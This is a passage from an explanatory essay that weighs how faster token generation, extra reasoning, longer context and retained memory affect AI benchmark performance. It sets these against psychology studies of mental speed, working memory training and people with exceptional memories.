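If tokens came 14 times faster throughout Cerebras's test, putting S = 5.6 and s = 14 into the formula gives f = 0.88. Before the speed-up, the model would have spent about 88 per cent of its time generating tokens. In a task that took an hour, that is about 53 minutes generating tokens and 7 minutes on everything else.

| Speed-up in token generation | Time for a one-hour task | Overall speed-up |
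|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 14 times | 10.7 minutes | 5.6 |
| 100 times | 7.5 minutes | 8.0 |
| 10,000 times | 6.9 minutes | 8.7 |
| Infinite | 6.9 minutes | 8.7 |

The ceiling of 8.7 depends on the assumption that the maximum speed held throughout. If tokens came only 10 times faster on average, f would be 91 per cent and the ceiling about 11.5. In either case, the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares consider physically possible would make these tasks only about ten times faster. Kelly described the same limit for laboratory work, but here the delay probably comes mostly from other software, which engineers can speed up far more than they can a cell culture.

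The test deserves some caution because Cerebras sells the hardware. Diario TI called for independent measurements, and OpenAI's announcement gives no test scores. The claim about quality is still plausible, since both modes run the same model. Er also describes a race on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 doctorate-level questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took 78 hours and 27 minutes to reach comparable accuracy. The comparison is useful to a customer choosing between the models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because they may write very different amounts for each question.

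The work on GDPval also got no better, since extra speed improves results only if the saved time is put to use. Researchers at OpenAI often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company says that Ultrafast lets them fit several rounds into a working day. The model can also use the saved time to think more about each problem.

### Ways to spend the saved time

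Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model write out more reasoning before it answers. Each token can build on all the earlier ones, so writing more lets the model work through a longer series of dependent steps, checking results and abandoning approaches that have failed. AI companies let customers control the amount of reasoning through an effort setting, which may range from "none" to "max".

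Another way is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the same problem several times. The attempts differ because the software usually chooses each token partly at random. Extra attempts help only if each has some chance of success and someone can recognise the right answer. Recognising it is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be checked by running a test, but hard when it is a business plan.

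A model's chance of success usually varies from problem to problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 48 very difficult mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, four of them both times, for a total of eight. If it had had the same one-in-eight chance on every problem, it should have solved about 11 across the two runs. The second run added only two because the model's successes were concentrated on particular problems.

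In search, a system develops several partial solutions and continues from those it judges promising. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an AI competition, describes a related method called a refinement loop, in which the system proposes a solution, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it.

A faster chip helps most with longer reasoning, because each step in a single line of reasoning depends on the steps before it. An operator can run separate attempts at the same time on ordinary machines. A search can run some of its branches in parallel, but each round has to wait for the judgements from the previous round.

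### Chess and Hex

Chess programmers were measuring the value of extra thinking long before language models existed. Players' strength is usually expressed in Elo points, and a player with a rating d points above an opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. An old rule of thumb holds that doubling a chess program's computing speed adds about 50 to 70 Elo points. At 60 points, the faster copy would score about 59 per cent against the slower one. A 14-fold speed-up amounts to 3.8 doublings, or about 230 points, and an expected score of 79 per cent. So a constant number of extra points requires a constant multiple of computation. The gain also shrinks among the strongest programs, which draw most of their games with one another.

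In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones studied how far computation during play can replace computation during training. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns claiming six-sided cells and try to connect opposite edges of the board. Each program had a neural network that had learned, by playing against itself, to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. During a game, the program used the network to guide a search through possible moves.

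A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the time. Jones also found that multiplying the training computation by 10 let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per game, until the search had shrunk to a single step. Extra training is the better use of money for a program that will play often, because training is paid for only once and search is paid for in every game.

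These results show that a fast but mediocre player can make up for weaker judgement in Hex by searching longer. But Jones used boards of at most 9 by 9 cells, the program had the exact rules, and every game ends with a clear winner. Vinge's sped-up dog would have none of these advantages in trying to prove a theorem.

### More thinking on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing intelligence defined as success on unfamiliar tasks. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and infer the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players, so it also measures how much experience the system needs before it succeeds.

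ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort. In the runs below, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
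| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

Each step up from low effort added fewer points to the score than the one before: 21.1, then 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off like this as thinking time increases. The table doesn't include the number of tokens the model used at each effort level, so, unlike the chess figures, it can't show how much doubling the amount of thinking improves the result.

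In the table, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, and ARC Prize does not explain why. The maximum setting was the cheapest, probably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves, and each wasted move uses tokens. More reasoning per move can therefore reduce total computation, but a plot of score against cost would not show this.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

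Researchers can compare the value of extra thinking with the value of a better model by giving several models the same budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) did this with 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

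GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so the same $300 bought roughly twice as many. Sol used up its budget on every conjecture but solved none (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Astra solved two, and later repeated both results in six out of six attempts on one conjecture and four out of four on the other. These repeats make the difference more meaningful than two successes would normally be. Sol had only one attempt at each, so it may have had some chance of solving them, but it was very probably less reliable than Astra, even with more tokens.

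A pricing mistake complicates the comparison slightly. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software charged it at Sol's rates and let its failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and did not count a third solution because it had cost $405. The software also showed Astra a remaining budget that was too high, and Astra might have paced itself differently with the correct figure.

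Astra's failed attempts ended because they ran out of money before they ran out of time. Faster chips at the same price per token would have produced the same two solutions and 66 failures in less time.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. In the official run, it had solved two for about $20,000.

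| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Repeated attempts helped with conjectures 1, 548 and 571, which Astra solved on some attempts but not others. On the two conjectures that it always solved, repetition added only some variety, as the six disproofs of conjecture 74 appear to contain three distinct arguments. Astra made about three attempts at each of the other 56, 172 in total, and none succeeded. A conjecture with a one-in-three chance of being solved on each attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts about 30 per cent of the time, so Astra might have solved a few of the 56 with more attempts. If many of them had such a chance, some of the 172 attempts would almost certainly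 have succeeded.

The experiment didn't give any of the weaker models the larger budgets, so it can't show how much money Sol would have needed to match Astra, or whether any amount would have been enough. Models also had to write their proofs in Lean, which puts them at a disadvantage when an argument relies on earlier results that nobody has yet translated. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof from an OpenAI model that came to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

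By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI did not produce them under Epoch's fixed budget, so it is unclear from them how much of the improvement came from a better model rather than more computation.

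A broader set of tests shows the same advantage for better models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI systems, ran three versions of GPT-5.6 at maximum effort in July. The flagship, Sol, scored 59 on the company's index, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 55 and 51, so maximum effort did not close the gap. Sol also came within a point of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost.

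### Finding a fact in a long input

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. The largest now hold shelves of books, far more than a person can keep in mind, but a model has to find the relevant passage before using it.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests this by hiding one useful sentence in a long stretch of irrelevant text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no important words, so the model can't find the answer by searching for "Dresden". It has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and notice the connection among thousands of other sentences.

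Modarressi and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the best models they tested, fell from 99.3 per cent on short inputs to 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens. The model's knowledge of Dresden was the same in both cases, so the extra text must have caused the drop.

Small models still have this problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a freely available Chinese model, scored 36.7 per cent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 per cent at 32,000. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent. On a more conventional question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent over the same range, so a long input lowers scores most when the connection is indirect. These models are far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late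 2026 would do.

The same comparison includes methods meant to raise scores without retraining the model. One adjusts how the model represents word positions, depending on the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 56.5 per cent at 4,000 tokens and 29.1 per cent at 32,000. Another shortens the input before the model reads it, which makes the text easier to search but can remove the sentence the model needs. It lowered the scores at every length.

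Researchers disagree about why models do worse on long inputs. *NoLiMa* scores only the final answer, so a wrong one could mean that the model missed the relevant sentence or that it found the sentence but failed to draw the conclusion. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test to separate these possibilities by requiring the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, in inputs of 10,000 to a million characters. Some versions add another sentence that contradicts general knowledge, which shows whether the model is relying on the text or on its training. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the problem to retrieval, the step of finding the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues instead that length does harm even when the model has found everything it needs. If that is right, a better search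 tool would solve only part of the problem.

A large library may also add little to what a model has already learned. Adamczewski and Bloom supplied their models with 476,000 mathematics papers, although such a library had made no difference to accuracy in an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. The models had probably learned much of that literature in training, and the papers could not contain the missing proofs, which nobody had written.

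### Keeping a record of earlier reasoning

Memory helped far more when it preserved the model's own work. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the cause was the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out again why it had made those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

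OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old material, it used compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. It gave no separate scores for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

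ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects, produced the scores in the table above, up to 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's context management, which for Astra retains its reasoning and compacts the context. With this harness, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, depending on the effort setting. It also finished about 3.7 times faster overall and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games it solved with both harnesses.

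Astra scored 96.7 per cent with no reasoning effort and the better record, but 62.7 per cent at maximum effort with only its notes. On these games, the better record raised the score more than maximum effort did. With effort set to none, Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain from the better record may have come from a fuller history of the game.

The comparison isolates the effect of context management on one model, because the weights and the games stayed the same, but it does not test larger memory in general. NoLiMa adds text unrelated to the question, and accuracy falls. The score rises when the Provider Adapter harness keeps text that the model produced while working on the same game, which compaction also condenses. A longer record was therefore useful when it was relevant and organised, which fits Richards and Frankland's view that forgetting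 detail can help a brain make decisions.

Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, well below the 62.7 per cent that Astra scored without them. The two scores come from different sets of games, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Astra's notes may partly explain the gap. ARC Prize found them unusually precise and dense, written in a shorthand that Astra had invented to record objects, rules and planned moves.

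Researchers also had to decide which of the two scores was fair. Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted settings that were available to all of a developer's customers and not designed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter harness better shows what a customer can get from one.

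With its better record, Astra at maximum effort beat the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. The people in the comparison had no scratch pad, so they had to keep the rules and their plans in their heads. Scores for people who could take notes would show how much of Astra's advantage comes from its memory, but nobody has published any.

By late November 2026 the test could measure little further improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and several rival models above 97, without stating the harness for each. ARC Prize does not consider these scores proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a benchmark.

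## Studies of speed, memory and intelligence in people

Psychologists can't run one person at several speeds, as a company can with a language model, so they mostly compare people who already differ in mental speed or memory and check who scores higher on intelligence tests. A smaller number of experiments try to change people's speed or memory and then retest their reasoning.

The scores are usually used as a measure of general intelligence, or g, the common factor behind people's results on different mental tests. One of the best single measures of g is Raven's matrices, a set of puzzles that each show a grid of patterns with one missing. The test-taker works out the rule and chooses the piece that completes the grid.

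### Reaction times and inspection times

Psychologists measure mental speed with tasks so easy that people rarely make mistakes and differ mainly in how long they take. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, used three such tasks. In the first, a cross appeared in one of four squares and participants pressed the matching key, much as in Hick's experiment with lamps. They took 316 milliseconds on average when they knew which square to watch, 383 with two possible squares and 477 with four. In the second, they saw up to five digits and then said whether a further digit was among them. Each extra digit added about 75 milliseconds to their response time. In the third, they judged whether two letters were the same.

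A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one that goes with the other. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and the time people took on speed tasks. More intelligent people were faster on average, but speed accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in intelligence. The correlation strengthened from about −0.22 when the task used a single light to −0.40 when people had to choose among eight.

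On the usual IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, someone one standard deviation faster than average would be expected to score about 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15).

Reaction times include the time it takes to move a finger, but inspection time does not. In an inspection time test, the participant briefly sees two vertical lines of different lengths, joined at the top, before a pattern covers them. The participant then says which line was longer, without needing to hurry. Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which the participant reaches a set accuracy, such as 90 per cent. It averaged about 50 milliseconds in *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*.

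Eisma and de Winter (2020), in *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?*, cite a pooled analysis of 92 studies, which put the correlation between inspection time and IQ at −0.30, or −0.51 after corrections. One of the corrections is for measurement error, which weakens any correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.37. The other correction allows for samples, such as groups of students, whose members vary less in intelligence than the general population.

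Inspection time depends partly on how people approach the task, so it is not the pure measure of how fast the brain takes in information that it once seemed to be. In many studies, half or more of the participants reported using a visual illusion as a clue, such as the shorter line seeming to grow when the pattern covers it. People also improve with practice. Eisma and de Winter filmed the eyes of 147 engineering students and found that those who blinked while the lines were visible were less accurate. When they gave 159 new students clearer instructions and some practice, this group was substantially more accurate. Its accuracy correlated only 0.18 with scores on a short version of Raven's matrices. Inspection time may therefore correlate with intelligence partly because intelligent people work out sooner how to do the task and pay closer attention to it.

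### The timing of brain responses

Schubert and colleagues also recorded their participants' brain activity through the scalp. A single recording is noisy, so researchers average many trials, which leaves a series of peaks at typical times after the stimulus. In this experiment, the early peaks came at roughly 90 to 140 milliseconds and reflect the processing of the image. The later ones came at 200 to 415 milliseconds and reflect steps such as evaluating the stimulus and updating memory.

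The 122 participants did the speed tasks in two sessions about eight months apart, and took a battery of intelligence tests in between. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate latent variables, which can't be measured directly but would explain why a person's results agree across tasks and sessions. Someone who is quick in all three tasks in both sessions gets a high score on the latent variable for speed, and a lucky run on one task has little effect on that score.

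Reaction speed had a correlation of 0.43 with g. The timing of the later brain responses had a correlation of −0.89 with g and accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in intelligence. More intelligent people were faster at this later stage but slightly slower in the early responses, where the correlation was 0.33. This does not fit well with the idea that intelligent people simply have faster neurons, since faster neurons should speed up every stage.

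The figure of 80 per cent needs some caution. It describes latent variables, and the timing of any one peak is a much weaker guide to a person's intelligence. The intelligence battery included tests of processing speed, which could have inflated the link, although the correlation was still −0.83 when the researchers used only tests of reasoning. A simpler statistical model gave −0.78. The main model also missed one of the two thresholds that the researchers had set for an acceptable fit. Measuring the peaks is difficult too, and *Exploring a Dynamic Template Matching Algorithm for the Automatic Extraction* notes that picking them out by eye is still the most reliable method.

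### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Even a perfect correlation between speed and intelligence would not show that speeding up a brain makes it more intelligent. Intelligence might make people faster at laboratory tasks, as the illusions in the inspection-time test suggest, or some third property of the brain might produce both.

A standard model of quick decisions helps to show what the speed tasks measure. In the diffusion model, the brain gathers noisy evidence for one of two answers until the total reaches a threshold. If neither answer has a head start, the chance of a correct decision is

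P = 1 / (1 + e^(−av/σ²))

where v is the drift rate (how fast useful evidence builds up), σ² is the amount of noise gathered per second, and a is the distance between the two thresholds. Suppose av/σ² is 2, so that the person is right 88 per cent of the time. Doubling the drift rate makes them right 98 per cent of the time and cuts the average decision time by 37 per cent. Doubling the speed of the whole process, however, doubles the noise per second as well as the evidence. The decision takes half as long, and the person is still right 88 per cent of the time.

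Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, report that several studies found correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence, much higher than for plain reaction times. The time people need to take in the stimulus and move a finger is not consistently related to intelligence. So the kind of speed that goes with intelligence is largely the ability to extract good evidence, which a faster clock would not provide. A faster thinker could still become more accurate by waiting for more evidence. In the example, doubling both the speed and the distance between the thresholds also gives 98 per cent accuracy, in about a quarter more time than the original decision.

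Schubert and Frischkorn considered whether faster brain responses make people more intelligent by letting them gather evidence faster. In a direct test, drift rates, which measure how fast people gather evidence, explained only a negligible part of the link between brain timing and intelligence. Schubert and Frischkorn think it more likely that the structure of brain networks affects both. White matter carries signals faster when its fibres are thicker and better insulated, and people with white matter in better condition tend to score higher on mental tests.

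Studies that follow children as they grow give the causal chain more support. In these studies, changes in white matter come before changes in processing speed, which come before changes in working memory and then in reasoning. A causal chain would produce this order, but children also change in many other ways as they grow, so only an experiment can isolate the effect of speed.

### Speeding people up with nicotine

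Nicotine makes people respond slightly faster. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* reports improvements of 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations in six areas, including attention and fine movement. *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) used this effect to test whether extra speed raises intelligence. Its 47 participants received nicotine through the skin on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

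Nicotine made participants faster at recognising digits from a memorised list, and the P3, a late peak in the brain's response, came sooner. The participants' scores on intelligence tests did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that this contradicts theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

That conclusion is a little too strong. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports a P value of 0.078 for the intelligence tests. A difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time if nicotine had no effect, so a small effect remains possible.

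A rough calculation shows what the experiment could have detected. Suppose nicotine sped up the later brain responses by 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.89 were entirely causal, IQ should rise by about 4 points (0.89 × 0.3 × 15). If scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.8, the average change for 47 people would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the experiment would probably have detected a 4-point rise. But if only the correlation of 0.43 with reaction speed were causal, the expected gain would be about 2 points, and the experiment would usually have missed it. The result counts against the claim that intelligence is little more than fast processing, but not against a modest benefit from speed.

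An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), had the opposite result. People scored higher on Raven's matrices in a session where they smoked than in one where they did not. But people know whether they have smoked, and regular smokers may do badly without a cigarette because of withdrawal. The placebo-controlled experiment avoids the first problem, so it deserves more weight.

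Nicotine may also help some people and harm others. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes an experiment in which a nicotine nasal spray improved the results of participants who did worst without it and impaired the results of those who did best. Timed brain stimulation likewise helped people with poor memories most. Nicotine's opposite effects could average out to nearly zero. Nicotine also changes the brain's chemistry in several ways, so its effects are an imperfect guide to what would happen if a brain did everything it did before, only faster.

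### Slower answers to harder problems

More intelligent people are slower at some tasks. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed data from 1,176 adults who had taken a test of 24 pattern puzzles, similar to Raven's matrices, with no time limit. People with higher g were faster on simple speed tests, as usual, but took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles. The correlation between g and the typical time for a correct answer was 0.50.

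The puzzles get harder as the test goes on, and the test ends after five wrong answers in a row. More intelligent people might therefore have longer average times only because they reached the hard puzzles. Schirner and colleagues checked this by comparing times on each puzzle separately. People with higher scores were faster on the first eight and slower on the remaining sixteen.

They also built computer models of 650 participants' brains from brain scans. When activity in different regions of a model was more synchronised, its decision circuit gathered evidence for longer before settling on an answer and made fewer mistakes. A hard puzzle has several parts, and someone who commits to an answer before working through them all will often be wrong.

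Guessing could explain some of the pattern. People who can't solve a hard multiple-choice puzzle may guess quickly, and some of their guesses will be correct, which makes weak solvers look fast. People who take longer may also be going through more steps, each of them quick, so the result does not mean that slow neurons are an advantage. It suggests that success on hard problems depends on using time well. A faster mind could finish the same steps sooner, but it would do no better on an untimed test unless it also took more steps.

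### Working memory and reasoning

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds, as when adding 47 and 38 mentally. Psychologists often test it with span tasks, in which people repeat back a list, or with updating tasks, in which the list keeps changing. In the n-back task, for example, letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the one shown n places earlier.

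Working memory correlates more strongly with intelligence than reaction time does. In studies that use latent variables, working memory often accounts for more than half of the variation in g, which means a correlation above 0.7. This makes sense for a puzzle like Raven's matrices, because the solver has to remember the rule for the rows while looking for the rule in the columns.

Working memory and the speed of late brain responses can't each independently account for most of intelligence, so they must overlap. Schubert and colleagues proposed in 2017 that faster processing helps people clear irrelevant material out of working memory, leaving more room for what matters. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* (2024) goes further and attributes what tests of mental control have in common to how fast people take in information. Other researchers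 have found that attention predicts reasoning and that speed adds nothing to the prediction. Studies often use different tasks to measure the same abilities, which makes the dispute hard to settle with correlations.

### Training working memory

If a larger working memory makes people reason better, training it should raise their intelligence. Interest in this idea grew after 2008, when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on an n-back task improved young adults' scores on reasoning tests. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the trained ones near transfer. Only far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones, would show that people had become more intelligent.

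In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled the results of 87 publications on working memory training. According to the summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, trained people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like the ones they had practised and by about 0.3 on other memory tasks. On tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic, the average gain was below 0.1.

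Adults did gain 0.10 standard deviations on nonverbal reasoning, which was statistically significant and equals 1.5 IQ points. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* explains why this may still be an illusion. The gain was twice as large when the comparison group had received no training of any kind, which suggests that some of it came from expecting to improve. The five largest effects all came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell for no apparent reason, by more than the trained group's rose. These studies measure the benefit as

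effect = (change in trained group − change in control group) / standard deviation

so if the trained group gains 2 IQ points while the controls lose 5, the training appears to be worth 7 points.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition* (2019). They also looked at training in music, chess and video games, and found that far transfer was close to zero in well-controlled studies. According to Schirner and colleagues, practice at responding quickly does not transfer either.

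### The defenders' reply and recent trials

Defenders of training argue that averages include many people who barely improved at the trained task and so had nothing to transfer. In a study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues found no overall effect on reasoning, but the children who improved most in training did get better at reasoning. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* describes an attempt to repeat this analysis, which found no such gain. The analysis is also weak because the children who improve most may be more motivated, and motivated children would do better on the second reasoning test too.

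Another reply is that the training is too short. Typical programmes last about 10 to 12 hours in total, far less than years of school. But *Cognitive and Psychological Transfer Effects of Length-Dependent Working Memory Training* (2026) notes that studies have found conflicting results on whether longer programmes transfer more.

The kind of training may matter more than its length. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 studies with 3,492 healthy participants. Updating training improved performance on span tasks by 0.18 standard deviations, but span training did not reliably improve updating. On outcomes outside working memory, such as intelligence and mathematics, updating training produced a gain of 0.12 standard deviations and span training produced almost none.

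| Outcome | Gain in standard deviations | Equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks like the trained ones (Melby-Lervåg and colleagues) | About 0.8 | 12 |
| Other memory tasks (Melby-Lervåg and colleagues) | About 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Nonverbal reasoning in adults (Melby-Lervåg and colleagues) | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Outcomes outside working memory, after updating training (Fu and colleagues) | 0.12 | 1.8 |
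| Outcomes outside working memory, after span training (Fu and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.1 |

This is the best recent evidence for far transfer, but it is not strong. The difference between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant (P = 0.076). Fu and colleagues also did not require control groups to do any alternative training, so expectation could explain some of the gain. Even if the whole gain is real, an average trained person would outscore about 55 per cent of untrained people instead of 50.

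Individual trials from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents* reports that adolescents with higher n-back scores were better at algebra, but that n-back training did not improve their algebra. *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children* found no effect of training on reasoning. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, a trial with 89 children, six sessions improved exact calculation but not estimation. *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* reports that trained older adults got better at remembering to do things they had planned. The gains were in skills that draw directly on what people practised and fall well short of a general rise in intelligence.

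Working memory may still affect reasoning even though training it has failed to improve reasoning, because training may not increase its capacity. The algebra study suggests that people learn to use the same capacity more efficiently on one kind of task. If reasoning improved by 0.7 times as much as working memory, in line with the correlation of 0.7 between them, a gain of 0.3 on other memory tasks should bring a gain of about 0.2 in reasoning. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found less than half of that. Fu and colleagues found a gain of 0.18 on span tasks, which by the same calculation predicts a gain of about 0.12 in reasoning. They did observe a gain of that size on outcomes outside working memory, but those outcomes cover much more than reasoning, so the agreement may be a coincidence. A device that doubled working memory capacity could have a much larger effect than any training programme,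 but no trial has tested one.

### People with extraordinary memories

Some people can already remember far more than others, through talent or practice. The best-known case is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied for about thirty years and described as "S." in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Shereshevsky could memorise long tables of numbers and lists of nonsense syllables, and recall some of them more than fifteen years later. Words and numbers set off vivid images in his mind, and he often recalled a list by placing its images along an imagined street and then walking past them.

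The images also caused him problems. Luria reports that S. struggled with metaphors and abstract ideas because each word called up a picture, and that he found faces hard to recognise because they kept changing. Luria once gave him a table that began with the rows 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5 and 3 4 5 6. S. memorised it digit by digit without noticing the pattern, though someone who sees the rule can reconstruct the whole table from it. The case fits the argument that good generalisation requires ignoring detail. But S. also had an extreme form of synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers another, and this may have caused his difficulties more than the size of his memory did.

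In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon showed that practice can produce a memory almost as striking. Their subject, S.F., had average memory and intelligence for a student. He listened to random digits at one per second and repeated them back. If he got a list right, the next one was a digit longer, and if he got it wrong, a digit shorter. He practised for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, and after some 20 months his span had risen from 7 digits to about 79.

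S.F., a keen runner, had learned to hear groups of three or four digits as running times. He turned 3492 into 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile, and remembered it as one item. He coded some other groups as ages, and then arranged the groups into larger ones. Early in his training, the researchers gave him digits that would not work as running times, and his span fell almost to where it had started. When he switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span dropped back to about six.

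A sequence of 79 random digits contains about 262 bits of information, more than the order of a shuffled pack of cards. S.F. could hold that much only by linking the digits to knowledge already in his long-term memory. The number of separate items he could hold in working memory apparently didn't change. His case shows how someone can improve more than tenfold on a memory test without expanding their general-purpose memory, which could plausibly also explain why working memory training has had disappointing results.

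People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say, without using deliberate memory tricks, what they did on almost any date in their adult lives and usually which day of the week it was. LePort and colleagues studied eleven of them in 2012, checking their memories against records where possible. The participants recalled events from their own lives and from the news far better than a comparison group did, but scored about the same on many standard laboratory memory tests, including repeating back digits.

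Their memories are also open to distortion. Patihis and colleagues (2013), in *False Memories in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory Individuals*, gave 20 of these people and 38 others several tests that tend to create false memories. In one, participants studied a list of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and many later claimed to have seen "sleep", which was not on the list. In another, they saw photographs and then read an account of them that contained errors. The people with superior memory were about as likely as the others to form false memories. So they too appear to reconstruct the past from fragments and general knowledge, though they have far more fragments. A digital record of the same days would not be distorted in this way.

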